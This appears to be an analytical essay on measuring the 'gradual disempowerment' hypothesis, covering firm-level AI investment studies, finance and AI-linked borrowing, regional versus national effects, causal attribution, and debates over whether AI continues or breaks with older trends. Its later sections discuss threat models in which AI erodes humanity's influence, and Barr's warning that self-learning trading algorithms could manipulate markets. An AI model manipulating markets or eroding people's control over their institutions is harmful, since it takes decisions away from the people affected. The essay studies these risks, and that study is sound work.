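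The instrument fails if those ties helped companies grow in some other way. Universities that are strong in AI also train good programmers and are prestigious, so Babina and colleagues control for ties to universities strong in computer science and to the top ten universities overall. Companies with more ties did not grow faster before 2010. These checks make the case for a causal effect fairly convincing, although the same graduates may have brought useful skills that nobody classified as AI.

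The gains depended on initial size. The table gives the difference in growth, in log points (roughly percent), for one standard deviation more AI investment. These estimates come from the simple comparison with controls.

| Employment in 2010, relative to sector | Sales | Employment | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | −0.1 | −2.1 | 0.8 |
| Middle third | 18.3 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
| Largest third | 20.4 | 18.2 | 24.2 |

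Babina and colleagues conclude that AI favors large firms, probably because they have more data. Their figures are better evidence that AI did not help the smallest third of firms than that it favored the largest, since the difference between the middle and largest thirds is well within the noise. The sample includes only publicly traded companies, so even the smallest third leaves out most small businesses.

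Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with a rise of 1.4 percentage points in the largest firm's market share, though this is significant only at the 10% level once the regression includes controls. No instrumental variable supports this result, and Babina and colleagues do not present it as causal.

Companies that invested in AI grew by launching products. They did not raise their markups, and they hired in proportion to their growth, so sales per worker did not change. These findings give little support to the idea that AI made large firms more profitable at workers' expense, at least up to 2018. They come from companies that employed specialists to build prediction models, so they provide little evidence about companies that now buy a chatbot subscription.

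### When size comes first

Companies that already had data, cash and computing capacity were in the best position to build AI. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and Amazon and Google invested billions in Anthropic in 2023. All three investors also run large cloud businesses, which rent out the computers that AI needs. AI has also created new challengers to these incumbents, in OpenAI and Anthropic, but both relied on the incumbents' money and computers to grow.

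Outside the technology sector, Babina and colleagues found that AI investment grew faster at companies that were already larger or held more cash. The relationships look like this:

size in 2010 → AI investment → size in 2018

size in 2010 → size in 2018, through brands, cheap credit and other advantages

The second path can create a false effect of AI. Suppose AI does nothing, and large firms simply grow faster:

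| | Share that invest in AI (%) | Growth, with or without AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 large firms | 80 | 30 |
| 100 small firms | 20 | 10 |

The firms that invest in AI are 80 large firms and 20 small ones, so their average growth is 26%. The other firms average 14%. AI appears to add 12 percentage points, but comparing firms of the same size gives the correct answer, zero.

Controlling for size can also hide a real effect if the researcher measures size after AI has changed it. Suppose two firms start at size 100 in 2010. AI raises one to 120 by 2015 while the other stays at 100, and both then grow by 10%, to 132 and 110. AI made the first firm 20% larger. A researcher who controls for size in 2015 would compare that firm with one that reached 120 without AI and also grew to 132, and would find no effect.

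Babina and colleagues avoided this mistake by measuring firm size in 2010, before most companies had any AI. Adding controls, including 2010 sales, reduced the estimated sales gain for the smallest third of firms from 4.6 log points to −0.1, so the apparent benefit to small firms was probably not real. In the instrumented estimates for all firms, adding controls raised the sales gain from 36 to 51 log points. Apart from AI's effect, larger firms in the sample tended to grow more slowly, so leaving out size had hidden some of that effect.

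The baseline date is harder to choose for generative AI. Controlling for firm size in 2021 would isolate changes after ChatGPT, but the largest platforms already owed part of their size to older kinds of AI. Controlling for size in 2010 would include that earlier contribution, but also the effects of a decade of mergers and low interest rates.

The main results of Babina and colleagues exclude technology companies, where size most clearly helped to produce AI. No comparable instrument exists for Google or Microsoft, because there are only a few such companies and none acquired its data or cloud capacity by anything like chance.

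### Small and new firms since ChatGPT

Generative AI could help small firms more than earlier AI did. A company of ten people can buy the same chatbot as a bank, without hiring a specialist or collecting its own data.

Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, date a company's adoption of AI from when it installed AI products, and find that adopters went on to patent more than other companies. The effect was not concentrated among larger firms or those with easy access to finance. A company's size may matter less for installing AI products than for employing a staff of specialists, though patents are a different outcome from sales. Bertomeu and colleagues found that during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, share prices fell most among smaller and younger exposed firms.

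Makridis and Johnston go further and write that new firms are entering industries exposed to AI and creating jobs that did not exist before. The claim could well be right, since their employment data include firms that open and close, but their article does not estimate firm entry. They infer part of the claim from wages, which rise more with exposure when the calculation includes people who change occupation. Americans also began starting businesses at an unusually high rate in mid-2020, shortly before the estimated effects of AI begin, and new online shops and consultancies would have appeared in many exposed industries without AI.

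There seems to be no good estimate yet of how generative AI has changed the rate at which new firms enter markets. Even a clear rise in entry would not show how concentration has changed. Suppose 100 new firms enter an industry and each wins 0.05% of sales, for a total of 5%, while the largest incumbent's share rises from 20% to 25%. The incumbent has then gained as much share as all the entrants combined.

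Makridis and Johnston leave open whether today's high profits will last or competitors will erode them. In Roytburg's article, Daco describes a precedent for erosion from the 1990s, when a few technology companies took most of the early gains before cheaper software spread through the economy and wages rose. Daco sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable, and the evidence so far covers too few years to show whether it will.

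### The growth of finance since 1980

Finance grew from 4.9% of US GDP in 1980 to 8.3% at its peak in 2006, according to the economists Robin Greenwood and David Scharfstein. Its share of corporate profits grew more. The sociologist Greta Krippner found that it rose from around 10 to 15% in the 1950s and 1960s to about 40% in 2001. Both shares stopped rising steeply with the 2008 financial crisis, long before generative AI.

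Greenwood and Scharfstein attribute much of finance's growth to asset management and household credit, especially mortgages. Asset managers usually charge a percentage of what they manage, so their income rises with stock prices. If they manage stocks worth twice GDP and charge 1%, their fees come to 2% of GDP. If stock prices then rise by half, the fees come to 3% of GDP, although the managers do the same work and have no more control than before. A boom in AI stocks would raise finance's share of the economy in the same way.

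Krippner puts more weight on politics. In the 1970s and 1980s, US governments lifted limits on interest rates and opened the country to foreign capital, partly to avoid unpopular decisions about who should go without credit. Krippner also showed that manufacturers and retailers earned a growing part of their income from lending and investments, income that finance's share of GDP does not include.

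### AI that trades and lends

Banks and funds use AI to make decisions, and they also lend money to the companies that build it. Only the decision-making involves AI taking over something people used to do.

Finance has used AI for decades. Governor Susan Phillips described its use in consumer loan underwriting in 1997, according to a Federal Reserve speech from November 2025. As with platforms, finance has not operated without AI in any recent period, so a comparison before and after 2022 can capture only what newer systems added.

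In a speech on November 16, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Barr (2026) described several risks from AI. If many traders rely on AI models, they may buy and sell in herds. Self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. Banks may also be unable to confirm that a customer authorized an AI agent to act on their account, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). This last risk is close to the disempowerment argument because it concerns whether people still decide what happens to their own money.

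Finance's share of GDP would not be a reliable measure of how many financial decisions AI makes, and could even fall as that number rises. Suppose fund managers earn $100 in fees, and AI lets competitors offer the same service for $60. Finance would shrink as a share of the economy while software made more of the decisions.

### The borrowing that pays for data centers

Lending to AI companies has grown very quickly. In November 2025 Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said only that AI firms might be increasing their use of debt, Treasury Today reported. A year later, AI-linked borrowing was on course to exceed $800 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

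Balance sheets show only part of what the companies owe. Barr put AI companies' off-balance-sheet obligations at more than $3 trillion and said they had grown faster than recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). In a typical arrangement, a separate company borrows money to build a data center, and a technology company promises to rent it for many years. The technology company owes the rent even if demand for AI disappoints. The loan appears in the separate company's accounts, but the technology company may not record its promise as a debt until the lease begins.

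Barr also said that increasingly complex financing could make it harder for investors to tell who bears losses. In a circular arrangement, for example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker records $10 billion of sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything. Reuters reported that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest stability report named AI as a risk to the financial system, and that complex financing was one of their worries.

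This borrowing will barely change finance's share of GDP. Statisticians measure a bank's output largely by the gap between the interest it charges and the interest it pays. If lenders keep 2 cents a year on each dollar, $800 billion of loans adds $16 billion to finance's output, or about 0.05% of US GDP. The loans themselves add debt equal to about 2.5% of GDP. A researcher would therefore see a jump in financialization in 2026 when measuring it by debt, but almost no change when measuring it by output.

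The borrowing can also affect comparisons between exposed and less exposed workers. Roytburg notes that AI spending competes for capital as borrowing gets more expensive, and that higher long-term rates are holding back homebuilding. Builders are among the workers least exposed to AI, so they are often used as the comparison group. If data centers push up mortgage rates and builders lose their jobs as a result, the comparison will understate the harm AI does to exposed workers. Data center construction also creates work for builders, which raises the estimate of that harm.

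None of this shows that people have lost control over capital. Executives decide to build data centers, and lenders agree to finance them. People also made the decisions, many of them bad, when railroads absorbed enormous sums in the 19th century and internet companies did in the 1990s. Total investment measures how much people are betting on AI. Borrowing even gives some outsiders more influence, because lenders can refuse to renew a loan.

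Executives may feel that they cannot stop investing because a rival would overtake them. This pressure is real, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to contribute to people's loss of influence. But it comes from other people's choices, and companies also faced it in earlier investment races.

A crash would make the indicators still harder to interpret. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* warns that the AI build-out risks long-term structural changes as well as a fall in asset prices. If loans for the build-out caused a crisis that lowered trust in governments, as the 2008 crisis did, AI would be a cause of the lost trust. But the damage would come through bad debts, and it could be the same even if AI replaced no one.

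Records of who makes financial decisions would be better evidence about control. Many lenders log when an employee overrides an automated credit score, partly because regulators check these decisions for discrimination. Some of these logs start well before ChatGPT's release. A falling override rate could mean only that the scores have improved, so researchers would also need to know whether employees still have authority and time to disagree.

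## Economic theory: from differences between groups to effects on a whole society

Comparing regions, firms or workers misses any effect that AI has on all of them alike, even when the comparison is free of confounders. Economists have met the same problem in research on trade and government spending. They can estimate the shared effect, but only by adding assumptions that the comparison does not need.

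### The missing intercept

Let xᵢ be the exposure of region i to AI, and x̄ the average exposure across the country. A simple description of how an indicator changes is

change in region i = a + b × xᵢ + c × x̄

Here a is the change that would have happened without AI, b is the effect of a region's own exposure, and c is the effect of the whole country's exposure on every region, for example through interest rates, prices or national laws. Subtracting one region from another gives

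change in region 1 − change in region 2 = b × (x₁ − x₂)

The comparison is meant to remove a, which contains the older trends, but it also removes c. In a regression, both end up in the constant term, or intercept, so economists call this the missing intercept problem.

Consider a country where half the regions are fully exposed (x = 1), the other half are not exposed at all (x = 0), and there are no older trends (a = 0). AI lowers labor share by 2 points in the exposed regions and by 1 point in the others. Since x̄ is 0.5,

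b = (−2) − (−1) = −1

c × 0.5 = −1, so c = −2

The comparison shows a loss of 1 point, but if the regions are equal in size, the average loss is 1.5 points. A researcher might halve the 1 point because only half the country is exposed, but that would give 0.5, a third of the true average. If AI then spread to every region, the loss would be b + c, or 3 points.

The comparison can also overstate the national loss. If exposed regions lost half a point and the others gained half a point, it would still show a loss of one point, although the national average had not changed. An estimate of b is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the national effect.

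In the example, we know that a is zero. In real data, a 1-point loss in unexposed regions would look just like the old decline in labor share, and most analysts would attribute it to that decline. Recovering c requires knowing a, which trend lines fitted to the US series could not determine precisely.

For political indicators, c could be nearly the whole effect. Everyone in the United States lives under the same federal government. If Congress came to rely on AI to draft its laws, people in Ohio and Nevada would lose influence together, whatever their jobs. (The study of 3G and confidence in government has a version of this gap, because its year terms removed anything that 3G did to all regions at once.)

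### How small spillovers add up

Part of c comes from national conditions and part from direct links between places. *Regional Data in Macroeconomics* treats these as separate reasons why a regional effect can differ from the national one, and adds that spillovers between regions matter if they sum to a large amount. The sum can be large even when the spillover to each region is too small to notice. For example, if a city's firms use AI to win $99 million of sales from firms in 99 other cities, $1 million from each, a comparison puts the city $100 million ahead of a typical rival even though total sales have not changed. Nobody could distinguish the $1 million loss in each of the other cities from the ordinary ups and downs of a city's sales.

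Researchers often turn a regional estimate into a national one by multiplying. In 2013, the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson scaled a coefficient from regional data by total Chinese import penetration, and attributed a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment to import competition. The economist Benjamin Moll notes in lecture slides titled *From Cross-section to Aggregates* that this method works only under strong assumptions. In the notation above, the simplest one is that c is zero.

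The size of the units being compared also affects what b includes. When a call center closes, nearby restaurants lose customers. A comparison of towns includes the lost restaurant jobs in b, but a comparison of workers within the town does not. Wolf (2023) argues that regional estimates are probably harder to convert into national ones than estimates for households or firms, because they already include some of the effects that spread through the local economy. Adding a national estimate to a regional one could count the restaurant jobs twice.

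### Putting the intercept back with a model

To estimate a national effect from a regional comparison, researchers usually use a general equilibrium model, a set of equations for how firms, workers and prices respond to each other. They choose the model's parameters so that it reproduces the regional comparison, then use it to calculate the effect on the whole country.

Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, does this for 722 US commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market, between 2010 and 2021. No survey measures AI adoption by zone, so Huang estimates it by averaging the percentage of firms in each industry that used AI nationwide in 2021, weighted by each industry's share of the zone's jobs. A boom in an American industry could raise both AI adoption and hiring, so Huang uses an instrumental variable based on AI adoption by European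 firms and each zone's job mix in 1990.

A one-standard-deviation increase in a zone's exposure to AI lowered the share of working-age people with jobs by 0.98 percentage points relative to other zones, and wages by 2.3%. Exposure in 2010–2021 was not significantly related to employment changes between 1980 and 2010, which is evidence against the explanation that these zones were already in long-running decline.

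In Huang's model, a firm can pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, which then does some of its workers' tasks more cheaply. The zones trade with each other, and households decide how much to work. The national results are for one additional adopter in every thousand firms. On that scale the regional coefficient is about −0.75 points of employment, while the model's baseline gives a national gain of 0.14 points. Huang does not report c, but it follows from these two numbers:

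b = −0.75

b + c = +0.14, so c = +0.89

The sign flips because AI raises national income in the model, and people spend part of the extra income on services and other work that AI does not do. This spending creates jobs in every zone, so its effect cancels out of any comparison between zones.

The result depends heavily on how much a firm saves when AI takes over a task. The baseline of 27% comes from two experiments with generative AI, one on writing and one on customer service. Huang's employment data end in 2021 and mostly reflect older tools, such as machine vision, which may have saved less. With smaller savings, firms still replace workers, but prices fall less and national income rises less, so there is less new demand to make up for the lost jobs. For savings below 30%, the national effect ranges from −0.20 to +0.15 points on employment and from −0.8% to +1.0% on wages, so the regional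 data do not determine whether the national effect is positive or negative.

That range also leaves out some of the uncertainty. It reflects different assumptions about the savings and about the supply of AI, but the model treats the regional estimates as exact, even though the standard error for the wage estimate is about half the size of the estimate. The model also assumes that goods move between zones at no cost and that workers never move. In reality, people who lose jobs in one city may look for work in another and push down pay there.

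Some of the baseline's other results are hard to believe. One more adopter per thousand firms raises national output by 5.45%. At that rate, ten more per thousand would raise it by over half, yet about 6% of firms in the most AI-intensive industry were already using AI by 2021. The effect is large partly because the adopters in the model are the most productive firms, but its size is still a reason to distrust the model's c.

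As in the US industry estimates, labor's share of income falls even though employment and pay rise. In the baseline, wages rise by 1% and non-labor income by almost 30%.

Richer models have this sensitivity too. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, model workers who have several kinds of skill, choose occupations and learn on the job. In the model, AI can speed up a task, take it over, or make it simple enough for less skilled people. Average wages rise by 28% in their scenario of moderate AI progress, but by only 0.3% when they add the cost of adopting AI, which is higher for less skilled workers. Adoption costs have less effect on the fall in wage inequality. The ratio of 90th to 10th percentile wages drops by 24% without these costs and by 15% with them.

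The model assumes that labor markets are perfectly competitive, so workers always earn exactly what they add to output. This simplification is standard and reasonable for predicting which occupations will grow, but it matters particularly for disempowerment. Labor share is used as an indicator of influence because it may reflect bargaining power. Nobody in this model has bargaining power, so the model can't show anyone losing it.

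### A statistical alternative

In *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025) try to estimate the national effect with fewer assumptions about how the economy works. Their main example is government spending, which rises more in Virginia than in Wisconsin when the national total rises. National spending has therefore probably jumped if spending and output both rise more in Virginia than in Wisconsin, in the proportion expected from earlier research on how much a state's output responds to government spending there. Matthes and colleagues use many such comparisons to date the national jumps, and then look at how national output changed.

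They still require the assumptions that the underlying shocks are unrelated to each other and that a few common factors explain how the regions move together. They also require a lot of data. The method gave little information about the national effect of government spending when applied to annual state figures, but applying it to quarterly county figures showed that stock market wealth has large effects on national employment and total pay.

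AI would be a difficult case for this method. Government spending and stock prices go up and down, so researchers can observe the country's response many times. Since 2022, use of generative AI has only risen, and so have several other things. The method might work better on sudden changes, such as the release of a much more capable model, if they affected some regions more than others and the indicator responded within a quarter or two.

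Nothing comparable seems to exist for trust or culture. Economists can model wages because they have a fairly well-tested account of why firms hire people. No one has an equally good account of why citizens trust a parliament, so it will be some time before anyone can produce even a disputed estimate of c for trust.

### Dividing a loss between causes that interact

The formula with a, b and c adds AI's effect to the older trends as if neither changed the other. But AI may do more damage where older trends have already weakened people's position. For example, a firm that saves money with AI can keep the savings if its workers have no union strong enough to make it share them.

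In this invented case, the numbers are points lost from an indicator:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without older trends | 0 | 1 |
| With older trends | 4 | 8 |

The separate effects add up to 5, and the other 3 points appear only when both causes are present. AI's contribution depends on the order in which we add the causes:

AI first: 1 − 0 = 1

AI second: 8 − 4 = 4

average of the two orders: 2.5

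AI was therefore responsible for 12.5%, 50% or 31% of the loss, depending on the question. A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs the 50% figure, because the older trends would remain after the restriction. That figure is also based on the usual definition of AI's effect, the observed outcome minus the outcome without AI. The 12.5% figure is based on AI's effect in a society that had avoided the older trends.

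By the same reasoning, a government that could reverse the older trends would recover 7 of the 8 points. The shares attributed to AI (half) and to the older trends (seven-eighths) add up to more than 100%, much like the overlapping explanations for the decline in labor share.

Averaging over the orders, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, at least makes the parts add up: 2.5 for AI and 5.5 for the older trends. But the answer depends on how many causes we count. Split the older trends into weak unions and globalization, each worth 2 points, and let AI's extra damage appear only where both are present. AI then adds 1 point if it comes first or second and 4 points if it comes last, for an average of

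(1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2

AI's contribution has dropped by half a point only because the list of causes changed. Anyone who publishes a single percentage "due to AI" should therefore say which rule they used and which other causes they included.

The 4, AI's effect when added to the older trends, is also easier to estimate than the 1, its effect without them. To estimate the 4, researchers can look for places that have had the older trends but little AI. No country has adopted AI without also going through several decades of globalization and corporate growth, so researchers have to extrapolate the 1, which makes the average of 2.5 less reliable too.

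If causes interact, an estimate from one country may not apply to another. Even if the Danish study is right about Denmark, with its collective agreements, chatbots could affect pay more in the United States.

### When AI's effect begins

Before-and-after estimates need a date before which AI had no effect. Most recent studies use November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Huang uses 2010, because AI research had made little progress by then, and assumes no firm had adopted AI at that point. Someone who dates AI from ChatGPT would treat all of Huang's data as a baseline without AI.

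For influence over markets and opinion, even 2010 looks late, because trading algorithms, targeted advertising and recommendation systems were all in wide use by then. Each took over choices that people used to make, such as when to sell a share or which story to put at the top of the page.

The date can matter more than the data. Take an indicator that falls by 0.1 points a year until 2010, by 0.2 points a year from 2010 to 2022, and by 0.3 points a year after that:

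| AI begins in | Trend without AI (points a year) | AI's effect by 2026 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −0.2 | 4 × (−0.1) = −0.4 |
| 2010 | −0.1 | 12 × (−0.1) + 4 × (−0.2) = −2.0 |

The earlier date makes AI's effect five times as large, because it moves part of the older trend from the baseline into the treatment.

For platforms, there is a good case for dating AI's contribution early, because they steer people with ranking software. But the definition of AI can also become too broad. If AI means any technology for processing information about people that helps turn money into influence, it includes opinion polls and direct mail. AI would then be a cause of most of the growth in corporate power over the past century, and the hypothesis would have little to do with AI in particular.

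A more defensible approach is to pick a separate date for each indicator, based on when software began making the relevant decisions, and to commit to it before looking at the numbers. But large platforms have used software to rank things for almost as long as they have existed, so dating them this way leaves hardly any baseline.

### Continuation or break

The choice of date is partly a disagreement about the hypothesis, and its proponents are not all on the same side. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in the original version of *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental improvements in AI can undermine human influence over the systems society depends on. Jedlička quotes them as describing "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". The coauthor who suggested that advertising and money in politics may already be part of the process goes further, because on this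 view AI continues an older process.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another coauthor, puts more emphasis on how AI could break with past trends. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit focused on AI and other global problems, Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them, and freedom and private property happened to be the best way to produce growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud says, and AI could end that need. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar point about culture, which until now has had to keep people economically productive. That constraint would disappear once AI makes human labor obsolete.

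The two views imply different relationships between people's influence and the share of work that still requires them. If influence falls in proportion to that share, AI that can replace people in 5% of work has already reduced their influence by about 5%, and a good enough study should be able to detect the loss. If influence holds until AI can do 90% of the work and then collapses, even a good study would not find a loss yet.

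The Danish results, the US industry estimates and the payroll figures on young workers therefore bear directly on the continuation view. They matter very little for the break view, because even estimates of exactly zero would not count against it. The break view is even harder to test if only the end point matters. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) defines permanent disempowerment as a state in which humanity can no longer meaningfully influence the direction of civilization, so a society that had lost half its influence would not yet meet the definition.

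Duvenaud holds a qualified version of the break view. In the same interview, Duvenaud says disempowerment is already happening in a few small ways, and gives clickbait as an example of a market pushing toward something that neither its makers nor its viewers much want. Duvenaud also expects people's connection to the state to weaken gradually, perhaps until a coup or some other sudden event finishes the process. On this view, the pressures are old and continuing, and the break comes when people's usefulness no longer holds those pressures back.

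This combined position is probably the most plausible version of the hypothesis, but it is hard to test because a supporter can switch between its two halves depending on the evidence.

### Resistance as part of AI's effect

Jedlička's August 2026 critique applies to both views. Jedlička faults the gradual scenarios for technological determinism, meaning that they treat society as passively shaped by technology. They project current trends forward while holding people's attitudes fixed. Jedlička would instead specify the mechanisms through which people respond.

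One of these mechanisms is interpretation, in which beliefs about AI could change what happens before AI does much itself. A bank can fail in this way, whatever the state of its accounts, if enough customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Other mechanisms include political mobilization, countries adopting AI at different speeds, and reactance, the urge to resist when people feel that someone is taking away their freedom. Jedlička compares an invention to an open door that people decide whether to go through, a metaphor borrowed from a history of military technology.

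Proponents would probably reply that resistance needs leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a mass refusal to pay income tax works because the state needs the money. If AI removes those needs, people could still object, but they would lose that leverage. Duvenaud adds in the 80,000 Hours interview that people often fail to stop disasters they see coming, such as the First World War, and that governments may not let citizens use AI to organize effective protests against them.

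The reply is convincing only if the resistance comes late. People have the most leverage now, while the economy still depends on them, and Jedlička expects the strongest reactions to come before advanced AI arrives, as people anticipate it. Duvenaud also allows that well-behaved AI could help people see what is happening and coordinate against it, and considers it unclear which force would be stronger. The complaint that there is no opposing feedback therefore applies more to the scenarios in the paper than to Duvenaud's own account. The remaining dispute is mostly about timing, and nobody has good evidence about that.

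For measurement, any resistance that AI provokes counts as part of AI's effect, and a national response would be included in c. Suppose AI lowers labor share by 3 points in exposed regions, which contain half the economy, and Congress responds with a law that raises it by 2 points everywhere. Labor share then falls by a net 1 point in exposed regions and rises by 2 points in the others. Comparing the two groups would still show a loss of 3 points, even though the national average has risen by half a point.

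### Whether the break view can use today's trends

A supporter of the break view could reasonably argue that the record low in US labor share is an early sign of disempowerment, or that the Danish results show no effect because AI cannot yet replace people. These arguments are inconsistent, because the first is true only if AI's effect is already visible.

The reason is a basic rule of probability. Older trends make it likely that labor share will fall over any four years, with a chance of, say, 70%. If the break view implies nothing about the present, the chance is 70% whether the view is true or false, and a fall is not evidence of anything. For a fall to support the view, it has to be more likely if the view is true, at perhaps 90%. The chance of no fall is then 10% if the view is true and 30% if it is false. For someone who began with even odds,

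confidence after a fall = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%

confidence after no fall = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%

Anyone who raises the probability of the view to 56% after a fall also has to accept that it would have dropped much further, to 25%, without one. Likewise, critics who treat the Danish null result as evidence against a future break have to count the shortfall in young Americans' employment as evidence for one, to the extent that AI caused it.

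Current data can still test parts of the break view. The view requires that firms drop people once AI can do their work as well for less money, and that governments neglect people they no longer need. The finding that large companies hired fewer junior programmers after adopting GitHub Copilot is some evidence for the first claim, and an equally careful study that found no drop would be evidence against it. American statistics since 2022 have little bearing on the second claim. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a better test because they need little tax or labor from most of their citizens, though even they have needed soldiers and police.

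Measuring how much organizations still need their people would also help, since the break view expects that need to change. Employment is a poor measure, because a person can keep a job that no longer makes any difference. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests a more direct test for employees who approve AI decisions, which is to send them cases they ought to reject and count how many they catch. If an employee approves everything, the organization could already do without that approval.
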